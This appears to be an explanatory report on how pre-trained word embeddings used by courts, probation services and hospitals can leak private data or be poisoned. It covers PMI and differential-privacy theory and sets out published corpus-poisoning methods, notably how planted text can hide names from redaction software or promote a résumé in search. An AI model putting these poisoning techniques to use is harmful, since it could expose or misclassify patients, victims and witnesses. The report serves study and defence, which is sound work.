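# Security and privacy risks of pre-trained word embeddings in justice and healthcare

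## What pre-trained embeddings are and how reusing them creates risk

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, arranged so that words with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Software uses these vectors because it cannot calculate with words directly. Producing good vectors takes a lot of text and computing, so most organisations download a pre-trained model, which another party has trained on general text such as news and web pages, and build their own tool on top of it. Courts, probation services and hospitals do this with documents about crimes, illnesses and family breakdown. This creates two risks. Whoever supplied the model or its training text may have changed how the finished tool behaves. The model, or the vectors computed from the documents, may also expose private information about the people the documents describe.

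### Static, contextual and text embeddings

A static embedding model is a look-up table that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. The best-known examples are word2vec, from 2013, and GloVe, which Stanford researchers published in 2014.

Word2vec slides a window along the training text and adjusts the vectors until the word in the middle predicts its neighbours. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, write the probability of finding the word i near the word 0 as

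P(i | 0) = exp(v_i · v_0) / Σ exp(v_w · v_0)

Here v_i · v_0 is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The sum in the denominator covers the true neighbour and a sample of words that did not occur nearby. Training raises the probability of real neighbours, which pulls their vectors together, and lowers that of the sampled words. Words that occur near the same words end up with vectors close together, even if they never appear in the same sentence. GloVe produces a similar arrangement by fitting its vectors to counts of how often each pair of words occurs together.

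The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For example, an invented two-dimensional model might represent "doctor" as (3, 4), "nurse" as (4, 3) and "bail" as (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 for doctor and nurse, (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0 for doctor and bail, and 0.28 for nurse and bail. Real models use the same calculation with more dimensions, typically 50 to 300 for static vectors, and the individual numbers seldom have an identifiable meaning.

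A static embedding gives each word a single vector, which works badly for words with several senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard example of "bank", whose vector has to blend the lender with the side of the river. Sensitive documents contain many such words. A discharge may be a patient's release from hospital, fluid from a wound or, in an English court, a sentence that imposes no punishment. A contextual embedding depends on the sentence around the word, so these three discharges get three different vectors. BERT, a Google model from 2018, produces contextual embeddings, and much of the research on clinical text still starts from it.

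A text embedding is one vector for a whole sentence or passage. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. A pre-trained language model turns the words into contextual vectors, and a pooling step combines these into a single vector. Mean pooling averages them, so a two-word note whose words had the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would get (3.5, 3.5). Developers then train the model further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, so that the vectors of paired texts move closer together and those of unrelated texts move apart.

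A passage's embedding has the same number of entries whether the passage is a line or a page, so it can be compared quickly with millions of others. Song and Raghunathan recovered many of the original words by attacking embeddings, and warned that people are tempted to treat sharing embeddings as safer than sharing the text.

### Why organisations reuse them

Three uses matter most in justice and healthcare, and public bodies already run search and redaction tools of this kind.

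One task is de-identification, which means removing or replacing names and other identifiers in a text. De-identification software is often a form of named entity recognition (NER), which finds and labels the names of people, places and organisations.

Agencies can also use text embeddings to search case notes. The system computes an embedding for every note and keeps it in a vector store, a database that returns the entries nearest to a query. A probation officer who types "threats to a former partner" can then find a note that contains neither "threats" nor "partner". The system can also pass the notes it finds to a chatbot, which uses them to write an answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

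The third use is classifying documents, such as assigning a diagnosis code to a discharge summary or a category to a court filing. Sweden's National Board of Institutional Care funded a related project, *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025), which prepares sensitive documents for statistical analysis.

Each of these tools is a downstream model, meaning a classifier, search tool or redaction tool built on a pre-trained model. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes how they are built. A publisher trains the general model on a huge body of text. A service provider downloads it, attaches a small component such as a linear classifier, and continues training on its own labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Users then send documents or questions to the finished service. Most of the tool's ability to handle language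 comes from the publisher's training, which the service provider did not carry out or observe.

Pre-trained embeddings are attractive mainly because labelled examples are scarce. In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) say that clinical research teams usually annotate 200 to 500 documents, a limit set by time and cost. They used a pre-trained BERT model to turn each hospital discharge note into one vector, then trained a simple classifier on the vectors for each of ten diagnoses. They varied the number of training notes from 100 to 10,000. With 600 notes, all ten classifiers reached 95% of the performance they had with 10,000.

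That is a strong practical argument for reusing a pre-trained model, but the study has limits. Its labels were diagnosis codes already in the hospital's records, because annotating by hand would have taken too long, so 600 may be too few for judgements that a clinician has to make by reading. Every learning curve also starts from BERT vectors, so the study does not measure how many examples the pre-training saved. The number can't be assumed to hold for court files, but the reasons for reusing a model there are much the same, since a qualified person has to read a court judgment before labelling it, and confidentiality makes it hard to send probation files to outside annotators.

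The other attraction is that one general model can serve many tasks. This holds even for the older static vectors, as Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) found in *A New Pair of GloVes* when they retrained GloVe on recent text. They consider static vectors still useful where computing power is limited or where people need to interpret the model. To test the new vectors, they replaced the default vectors in Stanza, Stanford's language-processing toolkit, with them and trained its name finder on news articles from 2023. They measured F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of findings that are correct. With the smallest vectors, of 50 numbers each, replacing only the 2014 set with the new one raised F1 from 82.1 to 84.6. A redaction tool of the same design would inherit the strengths and gaps of vectors its owner did not train, though the size of the effect on clinical or court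 text could well differ.

The same work also shows how little a user may know about a borrowed model's origins. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the documentation of the 2014 GloVe models, which people have used widely for a decade, did not record the exact versions of the data or how the developers had prepared them. They do report that the largest of the new models learned from about 220 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Of these, 68.9 billion, or nearly a third, came from Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post.

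### MIMIC-III, the usual test material

Much of the research on clinical text, including research on attacks, uses a single family of records, called MIMIC. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes data on 38,597 adults who entered critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and on 7,870 newborns. The database holds about 1.2 million notes, including nursing entries, discharge summaries and radiology reports. The patients were very ill, and 11.5% of the adult admissions ended in death in hospital.

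Before release, the team de-identified all the data to the standard of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which lists eighteen kinds of identifier. They shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the intervals between events the same. They searched the free text for names and other identifiers using dictionaries and pattern-matching rules. Anyone who wants the data must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement that forbids attempts to identify patients.

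*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), the successor collection from the same hospital, is larger, with 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Its de-identification process added a neural network to the rules, a combination that had caught 99.9% of identifiers in an earlier test on radiology reports. Even at that rate, if every radiology report contained just one identifier, about 2,300 would remain in the files. A manual review of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers.

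Researchers keep returning to these notes because they have few alternatives. Johnson and colleagues blame the field's slow progress on a lack of shared clinical text, which they attribute to the cost of de-identification. In November 2026, *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) presented a new redaction toolkit that still used real patient notes from the MIMIC family.

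This dependence limits what the experiments can establish. The notes come from one American teaching hospital and are heavily weighted towards emergency and intensive care. Names have already been removed from them, so researchers testing whether a model leaks names must first insert invented ones. The notes include no court or probation files, so the results apply to those only by analogy.

### Who can attack, and whom it harms

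A threat model describes what an attacker can reach and what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models, because attackers gain more places to intervene. Five attacker positions account for most of the threats to embeddings in justice and healthcare.

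| Where the attacker stands | What the attacker wants | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Writes text that enters a training corpus or search index | Change a result | People whose files the tool then misreads, hides or fails to redact |
| Publishes a model, or alters one before others download it | Change a result, often only when a chosen signal appears | People in the files of every organisation that builds on the model |
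| Obtains a released model | Learn about a person | People in the records that trained it |
| Obtains stored vectors | Learn about a person | People in the indexed documents, including victims, witnesses and relatives |
| Can only send queries | Either | People in the training records or the index, or the person whose case the query concerns |

Corpus poisoning means planting text that others will collect for training. It requires the least access, since an attacker may only need to post on a public forum or add to a shared document folder. Weight poisoning, which alters a model's stored numbers, has wider effects. Guo and colleagues point out that a publisher's tampering can survive fine-tuning on clean data, and that users will find it hard to detect or repair. They add that models built on the same base share features, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on another.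 A hospital that builds both its redaction tool and its document classifier on one download may therefore have the same fault in both.

The most worrying kind of tampering is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. NIST observes that an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data must also influence the documents that the system later processes. This is easier in courts and hospitals than in many industries because they routinely accept documents from outsiders, such as statements from the parties, referral letters and emails from relatives. An attacker could put the trigger in one of these documents.

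Some attacks exploit memorisation, a model's retention of specific training records, to recover those records. Membership inference determines only whether a given record was in the training data, but that is enough to do harm if the data came from, say, an addiction clinic. With static embeddings, an attacker may be able to tell immediately because, as Song and Raghunathan note, every word in the look-up table must have occurred in the training text. A rare surname in a table trained on one clinic's notes would therefore suggest that the clinic had written about somebody of that name.

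Storing vectors creates a risk of embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its vector. NIST's list of attacker capabilities for predictive systems doesn't include possession of vectors, but Song and Raghunathan build their threat model around it. Their attacker has some vectors computed from private text and some ordinary text from the internet, and can run the embedding model. Reusing a public model makes that last capability easy to get. For example, if a probation service indexes its notes with a public model, an intruder who copies the index can download the same model. The intruder may also want information that isn't in the text, such as who wrote it, and that alone could expose an anonymous informant.

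OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gave these problems their own entry in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list keeps it. An attacker doesn't have to break in, since Guo and colleagues also count the "honest-but-curious" service provider, a company that runs the system as agreed but looks at more than it should.

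The people in the right-hand column of the table almost never chose the model, and most will not know that one exists. They also have a lot to lose. *How to Keep Text Private?* (Sousa and Kern, 2022) illustrates private text with a made-up health record that gives a man's name and date of birth, his two weeks in hospital on a ventilator, his allergies and his diabetes. Removing the name is not always enough, because readers can sometimes infer missing details from the surrounding text. For example, a probation note may leave out a town's name but mention the ferry, the closed cannery and the only school, which could identify the town.

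Errors do more harm in justice and healthcare than in a shop's search box. A wrong category on a defendant's file can influence a decision about bail or supervision, and a search that misses an old allergy can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. Staff who check the documents a search returns will catch some mistakes, but they have no reason to look for a document it missed. An attacker who wants a record overlooked therefore gains more by keeping it out of the search results than by causing an error that staff could see.

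Disclosure is worse in that nobody can reverse it. A patient cannot replace a leaked psychiatric history the way a bank replaces a leaked card number, and a witness whose address has reached the wrong person may have to move. Withdrawing a leaky model from a website does not remove the copies that others have already downloaded. The custodians of MIMIC-III manage this risk by requiring users to complete a course and sign an agreement before they get access. A model trained on the same notes has no such controls unless its publisher adds them.

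## What theory predicts about leakage and poisoning

Leakage and poisoning are both possible because a few sentences of training text can noticeably change a model's parameters. An attacker may therefore learn something about those sentences by inspecting the parameters, or gain some control over the parameters by planting sentences. Researchers understand fairly well which sentences affect which vectors in static embeddings. In models of any kind, differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can affect the result of training, provided the developer built it into the training.

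### Word vectors as a compressed table of counts

A table with a row and a column for every word in a hospital's notes can record which words appear near each other. Each cell holds the number of times the row word appeared within a few words of the column word, so the row for "insulin" has a large number under "diabetes" and a small one under "fracture". *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that word2vec's best-known training method compresses such a table, even though it never builds one.

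That method, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a word vector w, for when it stands in the middle of the window, and a context vector c, for when it is a neighbour. Training raises w · c for each real neighbour and lowers it for k randomly sampled words. The upward push on a pair therefore depends on how often the two words really met, and the downward push on k and on how often they would meet by chance. The two pushes cancel when

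w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words met with how often chance would have brought them together:

PMI(w, c) = log( #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) )

Here #(w, c) is the number of pairs made up of w and c, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain w and c respectively, and N is the total number of pairs. PMI is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and positive for words that occur together more often, such as "Canada" and "snow". The term log k is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Levy and Goldberg's table, built from Wikipedia, would have had about 36 billion cells, and the vectors replace each of its rows with a few hundred numbers.

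GloVe works from the table openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, look for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

J = Σ f(X_ij) × (w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j − log X_ij)²

X_ij is the number of times word j appeared near word i. The terms b_i and b_j adjust for words that are common everywhere, roughly as the division in PMI does. The weight f(X) equals (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so that a few chance co-occurrences don't distort the vectors. Pennington and colleagues argue that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities reflect meaning. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "water", which is related to both, the ratio was 1.36.

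With either method, a word's vector is a compressed record of the words that appeared near it in the training text. This is harmless for a word like "ice", but a probation service's files also contain surnames, and the words near a surname may include an offence, a hostel and a drug.

### A rare surname and a common word

Suppose a clinic's notes yield 1,000,000 counted pairs, and the name of a diagnosis occurs in 2,000 of them. One patient's rare surname occurs in 20 pairs, 4 of them with the diagnosis. The number expected by chance is 20 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.04. The actual count is 100 times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 100, or 4.6. A common word occurs in 20,000 pairs, 400 of them with the diagnosis. That is 10 times the number expected by chance, so the PMI is ln 10, or 2.3.

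Suppose somebody adds four more pairs that link each word to the diagnosis. The last row of the table shows a different patient, whose equally rare surname had never appeared near the diagnosis.

| Word | Pairs with the diagnosis before | PMI before | Pairs with the diagnosis after | PMI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare surname | 4 of 20 | 4.6 | 8 of 24 | 5.1 |
| Common word | 400 of 20,000 | 2.3 | 404 of 20,004 | 2.3 |
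| Rare surname with no link to the diagnosis | 0 of 20 | None (log of zero) | 4 of 24 | 4.4 |

Raising the common word's PMI by the same half point would take about 420 added pairs, roughly a hundred times as many. The last row is the most troubling for a court or hospital, because four planted pairs give an unconnected person almost as strong a link to the diagnosis as the real patient has. In practice, the planted sentences would also put the surname beside other words, which would dilute the effect somewhat.

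The surname's high score also makes it revealing. The score is based on four pairs, which might all come from one note, and it carries over into the vectors that the clinic shares. Vu, Tran and Jiang (2019) warn of this in *dpUGC*, giving the example of a first name, a last name and "prostatitis" ending up with similar vectors.

Training gives rare words somewhat less weight. GloVe gives a co-occurrence count of 4 a weight of about 0.09, against 1 for a count of 400, and Levy and Goldberg note that PMI exaggerates rare words while word2vec gives them less weight. But the discount applies equally to all of a rare surname's pairs, so it mainly weakens the surname's influence on other words, and the surname's own vector is still fitted to only those few pairs.

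Dropping rare words is a simple precaution. Levy and Goldberg ignored every word that appeared fewer than 100 times in their corpus. They counted two neighbours on each side, so a surname with 20 word-neighbour pairs would have appeared only five times, and their filter would have removed it. The filter does not protect a patient with a long file, whose surname may occur hundreds of times in notes about that patient alone. An attacker who knows the threshold can also repeat a word often enough to pass it.

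*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that word2vec approximately compresses a normalised version of the table, whose values are close to PMI for moderate associations but always lie between −2 and 2. On that scale, the four added pairs move the first surname only from 1.96 to 1.98, but they move the unconnected surname from −2 to 1.95. This changes part of the example, because reinforcing an existing association now has little effect, although creating one for a rare word is still easy.

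### Words that never meet

Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, distinguish two kinds of proximity between words. Words have first-order proximity if they often occur side by side, as in "polar bear", and second-order proximity if they often occur near the same other words. "Horrible" and "terrible" seldom occur together, because using both would be redundant, but they appear in similar contexts. When Schuster and colleagues ranked Wikipedia's words by their PMI with "horrible", "terrible" came 3,675th. In a GloVe model trained on the same text, it was among the three words nearest to "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

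The similarity between two word vectors can reflect shared contexts or direct co-occurrence, and the balance depends on the method. Word2vec keeps the word vectors and discards the context vectors, so its similarities mostly reflect shared contexts. GloVe adds the two vectors together, which gives direct co-occurrence about equal weight. An attacker can therefore link a name to an offence without writing both in the same sentence, by putting the name among the words that usually surround the offence, and a reviewer looking for sentences that accuse the person would find none.

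Second-order proximity also makes it less effective to protect privacy by deleting every sentence that mentions a patient together with a diagnosis. Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences in which two months of the year occur together and retrained the embeddings. With vectors of moderate length, the months still formed a circle in calendar order, because many other seasonal words carry the same information. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" also survive the removal of all the word pairs involved. A patient's surname would similarly keep its links to the drug, the ward and the specialist. But the effect is probably weaker for surnames than for months, since it depends on many words carrying the same information, and a rare surname appears with few such words.

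### How closely real vectors follow the counts

The equation w · c = PMI − log k holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and real ones aren't. Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec fell short of the best possible value of its training objective by about 6% to 39%, depending on the settings. With k = 5, the gap was 39% for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% for vectors of 1,000.

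Short vectors keep the table's strongest overall patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which extends the account to how models arrange general and specific concepts, explains that each increase in length adds finer patterns. A single patient's link to a single diagnosis is about as fine as a pattern can get. A short vector for the surname may therefore reveal the general area of illness but not the diagnosis, though in a psychiatric or addiction service the general area may be all an intruder needs.

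Schuster and colleagues tested the theory on 250,000 pairs of common words by comparing the similarities it predicted from the counts with those in trained models. The best correlation was 0.56 for GloVe and 0.47 for word2vec, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also argue that earlier theories rest on assumptions that fail in practice, such as a word's two vectors being identical. Their corpus-poisoning attack is better evidence for the theory, because they based it on their formulas and it moved the vectors by changing the counts. The theory is therefore a good guide to the direction in which planted or private text will move a vector, but a poor guide to how far it will move.

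The theory is also about static embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found that its predictions match some patterns inside large language models, such as the circular arrangement of the months, so counts of neighbouring words evidently matter in those models too. But contextual models also learn from word order and long passages, which word-pair counts don't capture.

### A limit on what one record can change

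The co-occurrence account helps to locate leaks, but it offers no guarantee against them. Differential privacy does. Take a training collection D, and let D′ be the same collection without one record. Training involves random choices, so either collection could produce many different models. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, define a procedure M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

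P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A small ε (epsilon) means that the trained model would have looked much the same without the record. For a dataset of n records, δ has to be far smaller than 1/n, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

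Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model is trained. At each step, they limit how much any one record can change the model, then add random noise to the combined update. Vu and colleagues applied this method to word2vec in 2019.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Any method of deciding whether a particular record was in the training data, however clever, divides the possible models into those for which the attacker answers "yes" and those for which the answer is "no". Let S be the "yes" group. If the record was in the data, the probability of a "yes" is P(M(D) ∈ S), the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is P(M(D′) ∈ S), the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

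true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

*That which we call private*, a 2019 paper, states that under differential privacy the true positive rate of any membership test is at most e^ε × (false positive rate) + δ. Suppose the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1% and δ is negligible. With ε = 1, the true positive rate can't exceed 2.7%, hardly better than the 1% from random guessing. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the "no" answers gives a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate), which is 99.97% at ε = 8.

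The table adds two other ways to read the number. One is the highest success rate an attacker can reach when half of the candidates were in the data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that this rate is 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The other is the highest probability an attacker can justify, after a "yes", that a person was in an addiction clinic's records, if the attacker had initially put the chance at 1%.

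| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest success rate when half are members | Highest probability after a "yes", starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

All of these are worst-case bounds that hold even against an attacker who already knows every other record. Real attackers know much less, which is one reason models trained with a large ε often resist attacks in practice. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing body of work that connects values of ε with the measured success of known attacks. A hospital could reasonably rely on such measurements at ε = 8, but it would be trusting that nobody finds a better attack, because the proof guarantees almost nothing at that level.

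Privacy losses also add up. A hospital that trains a new model on the same notes every year, each time with ε = 1, could reach a total ε of 8 after eight years. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how fast the total can grow, and it grows more slowly if the hospital tolerates a slightly larger δ. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each, an earlier formula that they set out to improve already gives a total of about 6.3 instead of 10 if δ increases by one in a million.

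The same inequality limits poisoning. If an attacker plants four records, the probability of any result can rise by a factor of at most e^(4ε). With ε = 1 that factor is about 55, so a result with a 0.1% chance could rise to at most 5.5%. With a hundred planted records the limit is too loose to give useful protection, and an attacker can easily write a hundred posts on a public forum.

### One patient, many notes

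A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that most work on language models protects each piece of text separately, which gives weaker protection to people who contribute more text. They give the example of patients with several medical records. If a procedure guarantees ε for each note, the simple rule gives a patient with k notes a guarantee of k × ε, and δ grows by more than a factor of k.

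MIMIC-III has roughly 26 notes per patient, so a model trained on them with ε = 1 per note could have an ε of 26 for the average patient, far beyond the last row of the table above. The sickest patients, who have the most notes, would have the least protection. Chua and colleagues say that tighter calculations exist for the usual form of noisy training, so 26 is an upper limit, but protection certainly weakens as the number of notes per patient grows. The number of documents per person can also vary widely. In the emails from the energy company Enron that they used as test data, the median sender had 2 messages and the most prolific had 5,049.

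The remedy is to treat all of a person's text as one record. A developer can keep at most k notes per patient and add enough noise to cover k notes. Or the developer can sample patients rather than notes at each training step, average the gradients from each patient's notes, cap the size of that average and add noise. Both methods require knowing whose text is whose, which is difficult. Chua and colleagues assigned each email to its sender, although emails also describe other people. If a probation service assigns each note to the person under supervision, a victim who appears in only one file gets the same protection as that person. But if several women name the same man in their separate files, his ε grows with the number of files, so he is less protected.

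Copies cause a similar problem, and clinical notes contain many copied passages. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. By the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of copies, a short document that appeared seven times could have an ε of 14. Google reports these details openly, but a buyer who is told only "ε = 2" can't tell what is protected. Near, Darais and colleagues wrote NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) partly because vendors make such claims without a common standard.

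### What private training leaves unprotected

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the data used in the private training step. Many organisations would download an ordinary model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on their own files. *VaultGemma* warns that calling the result "private" creates a false sense of security, because the model still contains anything it memorised during its original training. This may be acceptable to a hospital, since its own patients are in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't protect people whose details were in the original corpus.

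Noise added during training doesn't hide the list of words. A rare surname in a clinic's published embedding table still reveals that the name was in the clinic's records, unless the clinic takes its word list from public text or chooses the words by a privacy-preserving method.

Differential privacy also permits a model to learn facts about groups. If most people on one ward have the same illness, a differentially private model can learn that, and someone who knows that a neighbour stayed there can infer that the neighbour probably has it. Differential privacy guarantees only that the neighbour's own record makes almost no difference to the model.

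The largest gap is that the training guarantee doesn't cover documents the organisation embeds after training. For example, it doesn't apply to the vector of a new case note in a search system, because the note was not in the training data. A hospital could use a model trained with ε = 0.1 and still store vectors from which an intruder can recover parts of the notes.

Protecting those notes takes a separate safeguard, such as adding noise to the stored vectors or to the similarity scores that a search returns. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores, and its results suggest that meaningful protection greatly reduces accuracy. In one set of tests, a chatbot based on Google's Gemma 3 model answered about 55% of questions correctly when it could search a database of 22,880 entries without added noise, against a baseline of about 46%. With ε = 1 for the scores, accuracy fell to 39%, below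 the baseline. It recovered to between 52% and 55% only at ε = 100, where the mathematical limit on an attacker is practically meaningless.

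## Experiments that poison the text a model learns from or searches

The theory of word counts predicts which way planted sentences will push a word's vector, but experiments are needed to find out how far the vector moves and whether a tool built on it then fails. Researchers add their own text to a copy of a public corpus, train a model or build a search index on it, and compare the result with a version built from the clean corpus.

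### Turning a change of meaning into added text

In 2020, Schuster and colleagues gave their attacker one of two aims. A rank attacker wants a word to become one of the nearest neighbours of another word, for example to make an invented word the closest one to "iOS". A distance attacker wants to move a word away from one group of words and towards another, for example away from company names and towards place names. The distance attacker tries to raise this score:

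J = [Σ cos(s, wanted word) − Σ cos(s, unwanted word)] / (number of wanted and unwanted words)

Here s is the word under attack. Suppose s is a surname with a similarity of 0.1 to one wanted word and 0.7 to one unwanted word. Its score is (0.1 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.3. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.6 and 0.2, the score rises to 0.2.

Retraining the vectors to test each change to the text took about four hours in this set-up, so Schuster and colleagues estimated each similarity from the co-occurrence counts that the vectors compress. A program then raised the word's counts in small steps, each time choosing the step that improved the score most for the amount of text it added. Finding the counts took three and a half minutes on average.

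The last step converts the new counts into sequences of up to 11 words, which needn't be grammatical. Some contain only the attacked word and its target. Others surround the attacked word with ten words that usually appear near the target. The researchers added the sequences to the corpus as separate lines, shuffled everything and trained new vectors.

The first test used a full copy of Wikipedia from January 2018 and 100 random pairs of fairly common words. Before the attack, the median source word was the 192,073rd nearest neighbour of its target, about halfway down GloVe's vocabulary of 400,000. With a limit of 1,250 additions per pair, it became the 2nd nearest. The attack worked less well on word2vec, where the median rank went from 182,550th to 37th, or to 10th when the limit was 2,500.

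The attacker needed little knowledge of the victim. Even with only a random tenth of Wikipedia and wrong guesses about GloVe's settings, the attacker reached a median rank of 2. Sequences designed for word2vec worked less well on GloVe, but they still moved the median rank from 192,073 to 110.

### A planted résumé

Schuster and colleagues tested how poisoning affects a finished tool by attacking a search engine for résumés. The engine used query expansion, which adds to each search the words whose vectors are closest to those of the words the user typed. The researchers collected about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles to use as searches, and chose 18 common search terms. The attacker put an invented word in a résumé, where it could pass for a username, and added to the embeddings' training text sequences that linked the word to one of the terms.

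In GloVe, adding an average of 661 sequences made the invented word the nearest neighbour for 17 of the 18 terms. A version that added fewer sequences, 211 on average, did so for 11. In word2vec, the attack succeeded for only 7 terms, with about 215 sequences each.

When the planting worked and the search engine added one neighbour to each query word, the résumé's median rank improved from 88 to 1 for single-word searches and from 103 to 6 for whole job titles. Adding five neighbours weakened the effect (107 to 10 for single words), probably because the invented word had to compete with real related terms. An attacker could use the same method to move a file up the results of a case-search tool that expands queries this way, but a tool that uses text embeddings would need a different attack.

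One poisoned set of vectors can also affect tools that the attacker knows little about. In a separate test, the researchers planted only English text, which tied invented English words to 50 real ones, and then built translation dictionaries from the English vectors. The invented word took on the intended translation for 72% of the words that the Spanish system translated correctly, 58% for Italian and 51% for German.

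The experiments altered only copies of the text, so they do not show whether Wikipedia's editors would have deleted hundreds of strings of unconnected words before anyone downloaded them.

### Hiding a name from software that looks for names

The experiment closest to redaction tested named entity recognition (NER) on social media. Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets and built two NER models on it, a weaker one that used only the word vectors and a stronger one that also used spelling and contextual embeddings. They picked about 65 company names that the models had not seen labelled as companies during training, then moved the names' vectors away from those of companies and towards those of common places.

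| Limit on added text per name | Stronger system: found as companies | Stronger system: mislabelled as places | Weaker system: found as companies | Weaker system: mislabelled as places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/40 of the name's existing mentions, up to 2,500 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/4 of the name's existing mentions, up to 2,500 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/2 of the name's existing mentions, up to 5,000 | 6 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

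The strongest attack halved the number of companies that the better system recognised. The system's overall F1 score, about 0.42 before the attack, changed by less than 0.01, which would have looked like ordinary fluctuation.

The same kind of poisoning might make a redaction tool that depends on similar vectors miss one person's surname, and the tool's test score would barely change. Suppose the tool finds 4,900 of the 5,000 names in a test set, or 98%. If poisoning then makes it miss all four mentions of one witness, it still finds 97.92%.

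That extrapolates from company names in tweets to people's names in case files, and it could fail in several ways. Even the better name finder recognised only 12 of the 65 companies to begin with. Redaction software often adds dictionaries and pattern-matching rules, which planted text doesn't affect. Mislabelling a surname as a town may do no harm, because a tool that removes towns will delete it anyway. An attacker would have to move the surname towards ordinary words, which Schuster and colleagues did not try. However, the limits in the table grow with a name's existing mentions, so a rare surname takes fewer planted sentences to move, and most witnesses have less written about them than a company does.

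The researchers also ran the attack in reverse. They tied an invented word to known companies with up to 2,500 sequences, then gave the real company names that word's vector. The stronger system recognised 25 of the names, compared with 7 when it treated them as unknown words. In a redaction tool, this attack would black out words that staff need to read, such as the name of a drug.

### False medicine in a language model's training text

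In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues tested whether a few pages of false medical text can affect a large language model trained on a vast amount of text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes how the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told his hospital, NYU Langone, that the models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

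*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training text. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

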